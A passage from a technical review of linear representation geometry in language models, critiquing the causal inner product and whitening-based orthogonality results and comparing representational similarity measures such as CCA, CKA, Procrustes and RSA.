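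They then computed the causal inner product between every two concepts. Most of the 351 values were close to 0. The larger ones formed blocks, with the ten verb concepts in one and the four language pairs in another. Capitalization was also noticeably similar to the language pairs other than French-to-Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, while German capitalizes all nouns.

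In the last experiment, Park and colleagues steered the model by adding α times Σ_γ⁻¹γ_W to the final activation, using 15 contexts that the model would complete with "king", such as "Long live the". The male-to-female vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but left the odds of "King" over "king" about the same, and the capitalization vector did the reverse. With the male-to-female vector, "queen" had become the most likely next token after "Long live the" at α = 0.2, and "king" was no longer among the top five at α = 0.4.

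The steering result adds less evidence than it seems to. Adding αΣ_γ⁻¹γ_W to the final activation changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by exactly

αγ_WᵀΣ_γ⁻¹(γ("queen") − γ("king")),

which is α times a causal inner product between a concept and a word pair. The effect has to be linear in α, and its size repeats what the projections had already measured. The same applies to a check in which Park and colleagues plotted the scores λ_Wᵀγ and λ_Zᵀγ for all 32,000 tokens and found no correlation for separable concepts. With λ_W = Σ_γ⁻¹γ_W, the covariance of those scores is

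γ_WᵀΣ_γ⁻¹Σ_γΣ_γ⁻¹γ_Z = γ_WᵀΣ_γ⁻¹γ_Z,

the inner product they had already computed. A less circular test used text from Wikipedia. The French-to-Spanish displacement separated the activations of French contexts from those of Spanish ones, and the male-to-female displacement did not.

### Nonsense categories look orthogonal too

Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch extended the approach to categories such as animals and mammals in a later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They represented each category as a vector with a length as well as a direction. Their theory predicts that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and that the vectors for categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a *simplex* (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent). They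 reported both patterns in Google's Gemma-2B.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected that the same patterns appear where they should not. They ran the successor paper's code on categories of emotion, and joy words came out roughly perpendicular to sadness, although the two are opposites. They then made five categories of unrelated words, one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and these also gave perpendicular steps and a simplex. They got the same result with the original animal categories after replacing the trained unembedding matrix with random numbers.

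The number of dimensions partly explains this. Cosines between random directions have a chance spread of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4,096. Among 351 independent pairs, few would exceed 0.05. On a plot with a colour scale from 0 to 1, such values look the same as exact orthogonality.

Whitening pushes in the same direction. Let g₁, …, g_n be the centred and whitened unembedding vectors of n tokens. Their covariance is the identity, so for any token i, the squared dot products with all n tokens add up to n‖g_i‖². If all the vectors have the same length, ‖g_i‖² is d. Removing the token's product with itself and dividing by the lengths gives the mean squared cosine with the other tokens:

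(n − d)/(d(n − 1)).

For LLaMA-2's vocabulary, the square root of this mean squared cosine is 0.015, regardless of what the model has learned. The mean squared cosine is also the smallest that n vectors in d dimensions can have, a result known as the Welch bound. Real unembedding vectors differ in length, so the figure is approximate, but whitening still brings tokens about as close to mutually perpendicular as the space allows. When d is at least n − 1, whitening causes the total collapse described in the section on estimating the covariance.

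The perpendicular steps in hierarchies have a further cause. Suppose that the whitened tokens are exactly perpendicular with length 1, and that each category's vector is the average of its tokens. Let A be a category with a members and B a subcategory with b of them. The dot product of the two averages is b × 1/(ab) = 1/a, and the squared length of A's average is also 1/a. Therefore

m_A · (m_B − m_A) = 1/a − 1/a = 0.

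The step from A to B is perpendicular to A because B's tokens are also in A, regardless of what the tokens mean. The simplices are even easier to obtain, since any three points not on a line form a triangle.

Noise in the estimates also lowers similarities. Suppose the shared direction makes up 0.2 of the length of each word pair's difference and the rest is independent noise. Two concepts with a true cosine of 0.5 would have an expected cosine of about 0.3 if we average 35 pairs for each, but only 0.09 with 5 pairs. Several of the 27 concepts have fewer than ten pairs, so a low similarity for one of them is weak evidence that the model separates it from another concept.

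### What the replies establish

The successor paper's authors replied to the example of opposites that joy and sadness are causally separable. Some contexts make words for both more likely, so their vectors needn't point in opposite directions. This is reasonable for category vectors, because the vector for joy points from the average token towards joy words, and both joy and sadness words are much more about emotion than the average token is. Using the critics' word lists, one of the authors found a cosine of 0.22 between the two categories. That is ten times the standard deviation expected for random vectors with Gemma-2B's 2,048 coordinates (0.022), so the categories are clearly related. But the reply makes the theory harder to test, because near-zero similarity counts as support for separability and there is no agreed way to decide in advance which concepts are separable.

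New controls in the successor paper's second version are a stronger reply. The authors shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which keeps the sets nested but removes their meaning. The steps remained perpendicular, as the calculation above predicts. They then estimated the vectors for categories and subcategories from separate tokens, so that shared members could no longer force the result. The steps were no longer perpendicular for the shuffled vectors, but they still were for the real ones. In the calculation, separate tokens make m_A · m_B equal to 0, which leaves −1/a instead of 0. For the real vectors to stay perpendicular, mammal words not used to estimate the animal vector must still have the expected component along it. The hierarchy in Gemma-2B's vocabulary is therefore real, although the original plots did not show it.

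*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) supports the existence of the hierarchy but instead derives its geometry from how often words appear near one another in text. In word2vec embeddings, earlier principal components separate broad categories and later ones separate narrower categories. The same pattern occurs in large language models. On this account, hierarchical geometry does not require concepts to have exactly perpendicular directions.

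The blocks in the LLaMA-2 results are harder to attribute to chance, since random directions would not group verbs with verbs. However, the word lists overlap. "Accept" begins a pair in at least three of the verb concepts, with "accepts", "accepted" and "acceptable". If three tokens a, b and c have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the differences b − a and c − a have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain −a. For two concepts with n₁ and n₂ pairs that share m starting words, the expected cosine is m/(2√(n₁n₂)). The concepts that link a verb to its third-person form and to its past form have 32 and 47 pairs. If they shared 25 verbs, a random unembedding matrix would give them a cosine of 0.32, or 20 times the chance spread.

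Shared words could also produce part of the language block. English-to-French has a high causal similarity to French-to-German and French-to-Spanish but almost none to German-to-Spanish, which has no French words. Either a "French" direction or repeated French words would produce this pattern. Park and colleagues present it as an improvement over the ordinary inner product, under which English-to-French looked unrelated to the other language pairs. The pattern would be more convincing if it persisted when no word appeared in more than one list, or if it vanished when they shuffled the unembedding vectors before whitening.

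The link between capitalization and language is better evidence, because a list of pairs like "always" and "Always" is unlikely to share words with a list of translations. The link also shows that translations are imperfect counterfactual pairs. "April" becomes "avril" in French, so the English-to-French displacement includes a change of capitalization.

Whitening also improves on the ordinary inner product in some respects. In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were already nearly perpendicular without it, as Jiang and colleagues' theory of training predicts. But the displacement from common to rare words had a high ordinary similarity to many unrelated concepts, and whitening removed most of that similarity. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product did not reflect meaning at all, while the causal one still grouped related concepts. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder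 Architectures* (2025) similarly reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unembedding vectors found features with no coherent meaning unless the vectors were whitened first. Chance orthogonality cannot explain that difference, although shrinking a few dominant directions might.

### More concepts than dimensions

A causal inner product in the strict sense cannot exist if a model has more than d mutually separable concepts. It would make the vectors for those concepts perpendicular, and non-zero perpendicular vectors are linearly independent. If a weighted sum of such vectors is zero, taking its inner product with any one of them leaves only that vector's weight times its squared length, so each weight must be 0. A d-dimensional space holds at most d linearly independent vectors.

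LLaMA-2 could therefore have at most 4,096 exactly perpendicular concepts, and a model that writes in many languages about many subjects plausibly has more concepts than that. The same limit applies to *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025), which defines an *atomic inner product* under which any two different basic units of a model's representations are perpendicular. The atomic inner product describes activations, which depend on the input, while the causal inner product describes the fixed unembedding vectors.

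Many more concepts than dimensions can be approximately orthogonal. The Welch bound allows 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions to have a typical cosine as low as 0.015. A test of approximate orthogonality therefore needs a threshold for the cosine and a comparison with random directions.

### Languages

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, apply the causal inner product to the 28 pairwise contrasts among four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They report that most contrasts without a language in common are nearly perpendicular. They accept that whitening in high dimensions can cause this, so they look instead at which pairs of contrasts have inner products that deviate from zero. They find that these deviations follow known relationships between languages.

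This is a better question, but the overlap problem recurs. Of the 378 pairs of contrasts, 168 share a language, and some of those probably share words. Contrasts that involve German were also related to capitalization, as in LLaMA-2. The heatmap of similarities has no random baseline. The finding that the four languages of a family form a tetrahedron is also weak, since almost any four points do. The finding that related languages lie closer together within the tetrahedron is more informative because the method doesn't force this, although languages with similar spelling may share tokens.

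Marinov and colleagues also steered the models towards a language. The steering shifted the log odds of words in the target language in the expected direction, but it gave only limited control over the text the models produced. Changing the odds between two output tokens is a much easier test than making a model switch language.

### Real and random eigenvectors

One can test whether the axes along which whitening rescales the data matter by keeping the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and replacing its eigenvectors with random ones. Any benefit that remains comes from damping some directions relative to others, not from the particular directions determined by the vocabulary.

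Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, ran this control on the transfer of concept vectors between languages. The baseline method finds the rotation that best maps one set of vectors onto another. Their causal version whitens the vectors with the source language's unembedding covariance, rotates them, and reverses the whitening with the target language's covariance. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the causal version beat the baseline 50.3% of the time with the real eigenvectors and 51.0% with random ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.95).

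Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from the rescaling. But the method does better only half the time, so there is no measurable benefit to attribute to either the rescaling or the axes. The lack of benefit may be due to the ridge term of 0.1 that they added to each covariance matrix. If most eigenvalues are much smaller than 0.1, the whitening would have left the vectors almost unchanged.

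The test may also have used the wrong matrix. Acharya and colleagues multiply concept vectors by Σ_γ^(−1/2), which is correct for unembedding vectors, but the correct matrix for activations is Σ_γ^(1/2), as in the earlier comparison of the two weightings. If one direction has 9 times the variance of another, the correct inner product on activations gives it 9 times the weight, while the inverted one gives it a ninth, so their relative weight is off by a factor of 81.

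Whether Acharya and colleagues made this error depends on which vectors they whitened, which their paper leaves unclear. In their account of the experiments, they derive concept vectors from differences between final-layer activations, but in an appendix they take them from the unembedding matrix. Their null result comes from a fair test of one application of the causal inner product if the vectors came from the unembedding matrix, but it provides no evidence about that inner product if they came from activations.

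### Where concept vectors lie

Acharya and colleagues also ordered the eigenvectors of Σ_γ from highest to lowest variance and measured how each concept vector's squared length was distributed across them. In all 17 models, the squared length of concept vectors derived from activations was concentrated further towards the low-variance end than an even spread would be.

Random vectors also fall on the low-variance side of the reference line, because they spread evenly over directions while variance does not, so concept vectors should be compared with random vectors rather than with the line alone. Concept vectors were more concentrated in low-variance directions than random ones in 13 of 17 models, including all nine Qwen models but only four of the other eight. Sparse autoencoder features and linear probe weights also fell on the low-variance side of the line, so the subtraction used to compute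 the concept vectors isn't the only cause.

Differences between unembedding vectors, by contrast, lay more in high-variance directions for counterfactual pairs than for random pairs of tokens in the four models where Acharya and colleagues compared the two. They interpret this "dual geometry" as the network moving concepts into low-variance directions as it processes text.

The causal inner product offers another explanation. According to Park and colleagues, a concept's activation displacement is λ_W = Σ_γ⁻¹γ_W, which divides the component along each axis by the variance there. If an unembedding displacement has equal components along two axes with variances 9 and 1, the activation displacement has components in the ratio 1 to 9, and 1.2% of its squared length lies along the high-variance axis. The theory therefore predicts a contrast between the two spaces. Such a contrast is also evidence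 against the claim that both displacements of a concept point the same way, which Jiang and colleagues derived for a simplified model.

The agreement is only rough. The highest variance in these vocabularies is thousands of times the lowest, so the formula predicts a much stronger contrast than the data show. The vectors also differ from those in the theory. Acharya and colleagues recorded activations for the words themselves, and an activation for "queen" helps predict what comes after "queen", whereas Park and colleagues' displacement describes contexts in which "queen" is the next word.

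Acharya and colleagues then tested how much damage steering does. They took each concept vector's components along the 10% of axes with the most variance and the 10% with the least, then added each to the activations at four middle layers. They measured damage as the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the high-variance component raised perplexity by 383% and the low-variance one by 223%. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 4.8% and 1.8%. The high-variance component did significantly more damage in four of five models.

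That result covers only the 13 of 30 settings in which neither component raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, a limit that Acharya and colleagues chose after seeing the results. They did not show whether low-variance steering still changes the concept as much. If it works by changing the output less in general, weaker ordinary steering might do just as well.

### Choosing a map by maximum likelihood

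Word pairs restrict the causal inner product to concepts that single tokens can express. "King" and "queen" also differ as playing cards and in their first letter, and no pair of tokens captures the difference between truth and falsehood. Nguyen and Leng avoid this by using activations from contrasting prompts. They map each difference δ_i between a positive and a negative prompt into a common space with a matrix Ψ, scale it to length 1, and assume that the results scatter around the concept's direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a round Gaussian on a sphere. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the direction is then the sum of the scaled vectors. Mapping it back gives

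δ₁/‖Ψδ₁‖ + δ₂/‖Ψδ₂‖ + …

They consider two choices of Ψ, the identity and Σ_γ^(1/2), the map that the causal inner product implies for activations.

In the formula, the two choices of Ψ differ only in how much weight they give each prompt pair, because mapping back removes Ψ from the directions. With the identity, each difference counts equally regardless of its length. With Σ_γ^(1/2), a difference that changes the tokens' scores a lot counts for less than an equally long one that changes them little. If the ratio of ‖Ψδ_i‖ to ‖δ_i‖ is the same for all the differences, the two estimates are identical. Comparing how well the two versions steer a model is therefore a weak test of the causal inner product, because even a badly wrong Ψ could give nearly the same vector.

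### Variance over the vocabulary and influence on the output

Adding a vector v to the final activation changes the score of token y by vᵀγ_y. The variance of this change over the vocabulary is vᵀΣ_γv. For two vectors u and v, the covariance of their changes is uᵀΣ_γv, which is the causal inner product for activations. Two steering vectors are therefore similar under this inner product if they raise and lower the scores of the same tokens. This may also explain why steering along high-variance directions does more damage, since a step of the same length changes the scores more.

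But Σ_γ weights every token equally, however unlikely the token is in context, so it depends on the tokenizer. Adding thousands of Chinese characters to the vocabulary could change the angle between two English concepts, even if the model gives those characters almost no probability when writing English.

Weighting tokens by their probability fixes this. If p is the model's distribution over next tokens, a small step v changes that distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of about

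½vᵀCov_p(γ)v,

where Cov_p(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors with each token weighted by its probability. This matrix is the *Fisher information* of the output with respect to the final activation. It equals Σ_γ when the model gives every token the same probability, so the causal inner product on activations measures sensitivity for a model that has no idea what comes next.

Suppose that a model with 32,000 tokens gives "king" a probability of 0.8 and "queen" nearly all of the rest. One vector raises the score of "queen" by 0.5, lowers the score of "king" by 0.5, and leaves all other scores unchanged. Another vector raises the scores of 10,000 tokens by 1, but those tokens have a total probability of 0.0001.

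| Steering vector | Variance, tokens counted equally | Variance, tokens weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|
| "king" to "queen" | 0.000016 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 unlikely tokens | 0.21 | 0.0001 |

The second vector has about 14,000 times the variance of the first when all tokens are weighted equally, but the first has 1,600 times the variance of the second when tokens are weighted by probability. Only the first vector would noticeably change what the model writes.

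*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses the probability-weighted covariance to study when steering can make a model express a concept. It measures expression by the total probability of tokens that put the concept into words, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. At the final layer, the rate at which this probability changes as we add v is the covariance, weighted by p, between vᵀγ_y and an indicator that is 1 for those tokens and 0 for others. This covariance is the product of the correlation between the two quantities and their standard deviations. The indicator's standard deviation is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. When P is close to 0 or 1, small steps therefore have little effect, however well v matches the concept.

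This measure is more precise, but it makes similarity depend on the context. Two vectors can have the same effect after one prompt and different effects after another, so a general claim about their similarity requires averaging over many prompts. When only a few tokens have appreciable probability, Cov_p(γ) is close to zero in most directions. It can still weight activations, but comparing unembedding vectors requires its inverse, which is then unstable. The approximation also holds only for small steps and describes only the next token.

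Probability weighting extends to earlier layers, a case Park and colleagues leave to future work. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to an activation at an earlier layer, the sensitivity matrix at that layer is JᵀCov_p(γ)J, where J accounts for how the remaining layers transform a small change. Acharya and colleagues instead used the output vocabulary's axes unchanged at the middle layers, which leaves out the effect of the remaining layers. The increases in perplexity they measured are consistent with this limitation. In the models they steered, the top 10% of axes hold at least ten times as much of the vocabulary's variance as the bottom 10%, but at the settings they highlight for each model, the high-variance component raised perplexity by only 1.1 to 2.7 times as much as the low-variance component.

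## Comparing whole representations

Every measure so far compares two vectors in one space. Two networks have separate spaces, but we can compare their responses to the same N inputs. Let X and Y be their matrices of centred activations, with one row per input. The covariance matrices are Σ_x = XᵀX/N and Σ_y = YᵀY/N. The *cross-covariance* Σ_xy = XᵀY/N contains the covariance of every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other. The best-known similarity measures all summarise Σ_xy, and they differ mainly in how much they whiten each network's activations first.

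### Full whitening: canonical correlation analysis

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which Hotelling introduced in 1936, looks for a probe a on one network and a probe b on the other whose scores on the shared inputs correlate as closely as possible. The correlation is

ρ = aᵀΣ_xy b / (√(aᵀΣ_x a) · √(bᵀΣ_y b)),

which is the formula for MCS with two networks instead of one. Substituting u = Σ_x^(1/2)a and v = Σ_y^(1/2)b gives

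ρ = uᵀKv / (‖u‖‖v‖), where K = Σ_x^(−1/2) Σ_xy Σ_y^(−1/2).

K is the cross-covariance of the two networks after whitening each with its own covariance. The largest value of uᵀKv over unit vectors u and v is the largest *singular value* of K, which is the first canonical correlation. CCA then finds another pair of probes whose scores are uncorrelated with those of the first pair. Uncorrelated scores correspond to perpendicular vectors after whitening, so this gives the next singular value, and so on. There are at most as many canonical correlations as neurons in the smaller network. Papers usually report their mean or the mean of their squares.

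CCA also has a geometric interpretation, which *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) traces back to Hotelling. Each neuron's values on the N inputs form a vector of length N, and a network's vectors span a subspace. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two networks' subspaces. An invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't change the subspace, so CCA depends on which scores a linear probe could compute, not on how much variance those scores explain.

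For Gaussian data, a canonical correlation is also a share of variance. Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors*, write each coordinate in a matched whitened pair as the sum of a part common to both and an independent private part. A correlation of 0.6 means that the common part supplies 60% of each coordinate's variance.

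### No whitening: CKA and Procrustes

Linear *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the raw cross-covariance:

CKA = ‖Σ_xy‖² / (‖Σ_x‖ · ‖Σ_y‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It equals the cosine between two N × N tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the dot products of all pairs of inputs in each network. CKA is therefore high when the pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other.

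Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show how close CKA is to CCA. Let c_ij be the correlation between the scores along axis i of one cloud and axis j of the other, let λ_i and μ_j be the variances along those axes, and let p be the smaller number of neurons. Then

mean squared canonical correlation = Σ c_ij² / p,

CKA = Σ λ_i μ_j c_ij² / (√(Σλ_i²) · √(Σμ_j²)).

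The two measures add up the same squared correlations, but CKA weights each by the variances along both axes.

*Orthogonal Procrustes* alignment rotates or reflects one cloud to fit the other, minimising ‖X − YQ‖² over all matrices Q with QᵀQ = I. The minimum is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. If we scale both clouds to the same size, the corresponding similarity is the sum of the singular values of Σ_xy divided by the square root of the product of the total variances. CKA sums the squares of the same singular values, so it gives even more weight to the strongest shared directions.

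Linear regression whitens Y but not X. It measures how much of the variance in X a linear map from Y can explain, so changing Y's coordinates doesn't affect the score, but stretching X does.

### Two cases in which the measures disagree

Suppose that a is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, that b is 1 for French text and −1 for English, and that all four combinations are equally common. Network A computes the activation (10a, b) and network B computes (a, 10b). Then Σ_x = diag(100, 1), Σ_y = diag(1, 100) and Σ_xy = diag(10, 10). Whitening turns the cross-covariance into

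K = diag(10/(10 · 1), 10/(1 · 10)) = I,

so both canonical correlations are 1. CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different properties. CCA shows no difference because a linear probe can read truth and language perfectly from either network. But a statement's nearest neighbour shares its truth value in A and its language in B.

Suppose each network has 100 uncorrelated coordinates. One coordinate has variance 100 and is the same in both networks, perhaps because it marks full stops. The other 99 have variance 1 and are unrelated across the networks.

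| Measure | Same two features, opposite emphasis | One dominant feature in common |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean correlation) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The second case could arise in language models, where a few coordinates often have most of the variance. Two models could have a CKA near 1 because both mark the start of a text, even if they share little else. Recomputing CKA without the start-of-text tokens, or after removing the dominant direction, would test for this.

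*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that near-perfect linear CKA implies a low Procrustes error, but even a CKA of 0.99 may not be high enough. With 100 dimensions, it is still compatible with a Procrustes similarity of 0.50. The paper also proves that one network can predict another well by regularized regression without a high CKA between them.

### Intermediate amounts of whitening

*Singular vector CCA* (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2017, is truncated whitening applied to both networks. It keeps just enough of the longest axes of each cloud to reach a set share of the variance, often 99%, and runs CCA on those axes. Each axis therefore counts fully or not at all, and a small change in the threshold can reverse the result. In the first example, the long axis of each network has 99.01% of the variance. At a threshold of 99%, SVCCA keeps only truth from A and only language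 from B, and the canonical correlation is 0. At 99.5%, it keeps both axes of each network, and the correlations are 1.

Partial whitening avoids the jump. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, transform each centred matrix by

X_α = X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2)),

with α between 0 and 1. They then find the best rotation and take the angle between the two results:

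θ_α = arccos(sum of the singular values of X_αᵀY_α / (‖X_α‖‖Y_α‖)).

When α = 1, θ₁ is the Procrustes angle. When α = 0, both networks' representations are whitened, and cos θ₀ is the mean canonical correlation.

The length of an axis is the root sum of squares of the scores along it. The transformation changes a length of ℓ to αℓ + (1 − α), which moves it towards 1. In the first example, with one input of each kind, the axes have lengths 20 and 2. The similarity cos θ_α is 0.20 for α = 1, 0.28 for α = 0.5 and 0.66 for α = 0.1.

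The amount of whitening at a given α depends on the number of inputs, because ℓ grows with that number. Listing each of the four inputs 100 times adds no information, but it lengthens the axes to 200 and 20, and the similarity for α = 0.1 falls from 0.66 to 0.27. Dividing XᵀX by N before taking the inverse root would remove this dependence.

Williams and colleagues use the angle instead of the cosine so that the result is a *metric*. A metric is symmetric, is zero only for representations that count as equivalent, and satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. One minus CKA violates the triangle inequality. Suppose one network computes only a, another only b, and a third both with equal variance. The third is 0.29 from each of the others, but those two are 1 apart, which is more than the sum of 0.58. The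 corresponding angles are 45°, 45° and 90°, which satisfy the inequality because the first two add up to the third.

The difference matters when comparing many networks. Grouping two networks because each is close to a third makes sense only if the two cannot be very far from each other, and many guarantees for clustering and nearest-neighbour methods depend on this. Williams and colleagues used their metrics to predict the position of mouse brain regions in the visual hierarchy from the regions' responses, and to study a database of 432,000 artificial networks.

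### Too few inputs, and a test with matching layers

Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same value for every representation with at least as many independent dimensions as inputs. In that case, a trained network and a table of random numbers get the same score, because of the collapse described in the section on estimating the covariance.

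The problem starts well before that limit. For two unrelated networks, the mean squared canonical correlation is about q/(N − 1), where q is the number of neurons in the larger network and N is the number of inputs. With 1,000 neurons in each network and 2,000 inputs, that is 0.50. CKA also has a chance level above zero, but that level depends on the participation ratio γ, the effective number of dimensions, rather than the number of neurons. If both networks' responses have the same γ, the expected CKA is roughly γ/(N + γ), which is 0.01 for γ = 20 and 2,000 inputs.

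To compare the measures on real networks, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a 10-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy. With a good measure, this should be the layer at the same depth.

| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
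| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

CCA and SVCCA scored only slightly above or below the 10% or so that always choosing the same layer would score. Differences in layer width probably explain part of the failure, since CCA's chance level rises with width. In Transformers, where every layer has the same width, all the measures matched layers at rates well above chance, and CCA's mean squared correlation was among the best. The low scores therefore don't show that CCA fails on language models.

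CKA also tracked changes in classification accuracy across layers. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper, more than half of its layers had a high CKA with the last one. The accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### Which differences a measure should ignore

Kornblith and colleagues argue that the amount of variance along each direction of a representation is informative. Networks trained from different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, and gradient descent learns along those directions first. Whitening removes this information by giving every direction equal variance.

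CCA has an equally principled justification. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies models that score outputs by dot products, as language models do. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the space, an invertible linear map relates their final activations. A measure that ignores differences with no effect on the output must therefore ignore all such maps, as CCA does.

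But two trained models never produce exactly the same outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical outputs don't guarantee similar representations. They construct two models whose unembedding vectors are so long that the top answer gets almost all the probability. They then rearrange the clusters of activations in one model, together with the matching unembedding vectors. This changes which answer comes second or third but hardly changes the probabilities, and yet the mean canonical correlation between the models can be close to zero. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, so a low similarity is weak evidence that two models behave differently.

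The argument from outputs also applies only to the final activations. Earlier in a transformer, rotations are the only harmless changes to the whole residual stream because of normalization, as the section on cosine similarity explained. CKA and Procrustes ignore rotations and little else, so in this respect they suit the residual stream better.

### How the measures rank in recent benchmarks

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, compared 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of their six tests check whether similarity varies with differences in the models' accuracy or predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate models trained on different labels, on data with different misleading shortcuts, or with different amounts of data augmentation. The sixth checks whether similarity falls as layers get farther apart.

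No measure performed best throughout. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half, while measures based on CCA did worse overall than those based on alignment, tables of similarities or nearest neighbours. Even the language results were uneven, as those for BERT on a set of film-review sentences show. Prediction and layer scores are rank correlations, and the other scores are areas under a precision-recall curve. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the canonical correlations that account for more of the activations, and Jaccard similarity measures how many nearest neighbours two networks share.

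| Measure | Predictions | Labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Jaccard | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

Too few inputs may have hurt projection-weighted CCA here. The dataset's validation set has 872 sentences and BERT's activations have 768 coordinates, so even unrelated representations would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.88. SVCCA, which truncates before whitening, followed the predictions about as well as CKA did.

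Small differences in such a table mean little. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), each correlation with predictions uses 45 pairs of models. These pairs are not independent, because they come from only ten models. Scaling also affects the scores. On the label test, two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale each matrix to the same size scored 0.49 and 0.86.

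Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, instead judged measures by how well they separate 35 vision models into families, such as convolutional networks and transformers. Their score, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical standard deviation. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares tables of distances between inputs, scored highest, at 3.95. Procrustes scored 3.03 and linear regression 2.02.

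Measures that whiten less rank higher, but this ranking depends on the assumption that families should look different, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) suggests that the information linear probes can extract may be more alike across families than the geometry is, in which case a measure like CCA would correctly score them as similar.

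### Correcting CKA for small samples

The simple estimate of CKA is too high when there are few inputs, because it includes each input's dot product with itself. Those products are large in both networks even if the networks have nothing in common. The usual correction leaves them out.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that this corrected version is too low when researchers observe only some of the neurons. If they record Q_a neurons from one population and Q_b from the other, with participation ratios γ_a and γ_b, the expected value is approximately the true CKA times

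1 / √((1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b)).

Two identical populations with 300 effective dimensions and 200 recorded neurons each would have an estimated CKA of about 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues' estimator corrects for the limited sampling of both inputs and neurons, and it recovered values near 1 in similar simulations. Neuron sampling matters most for brain recordings, which capture a tiny fraction of a region's neurons. A researcher who reads every coordinate of a language model's layer only needs the correction for inputs.

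### Noise covariance in neuroscience

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) has four steps (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025, *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). Researchers estimate the activity pattern for each stimulus, compute the dissimilarity of every pair of patterns, compare the resulting table with one from a model or another brain, and estimate the uncertainty. Because RSA compares tables of dissimilarities, it doesn't require matching neurons to model coordinates. Many studies compare the tables by Spearman rank correlation, which uses only the order of the dissimilarities, not their sizes (*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, 2026).

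Neuroscientists often use Mahalanobis distance for the dissimilarities, but with the *noise covariance* instead of the covariances CCA uses. A brain responds slightly differently each time it receives the same stimulus, and the noise covariance measures this variation. It is the covariance of the residuals left after subtracting each stimulus's mean response from its individual responses. This makes it a within-class covariance in which every stimulus is its own class.

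Whitening with the covariance over stimuli has the same drawback as whitening with the total covariance of two classes, because it shrinks the channels that best distinguish the stimuli. Whitening with the noise covariance avoids this problem. It also does not force the stimuli to be equally far apart, because the differences between stimuli do not affect the noise covariance.

When computed with the noise covariance, the Mahalanobis distance between two stimuli is the Fisher distance, so it measures how well a linear classifier could tell them apart from a single response. Van den Bosch and colleagues favour it for this reason and because it improves reliability by giving noisy channels less weight. They consider the distance especially important for recordings from outside the head, where neighbouring sensors pick up the same signals, and less so for recordings of individual neurons. For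 brain scans and scalp recordings, they almost always advise shrinking the estimated covariance or using only its diagonal.

### Cross-validated distances

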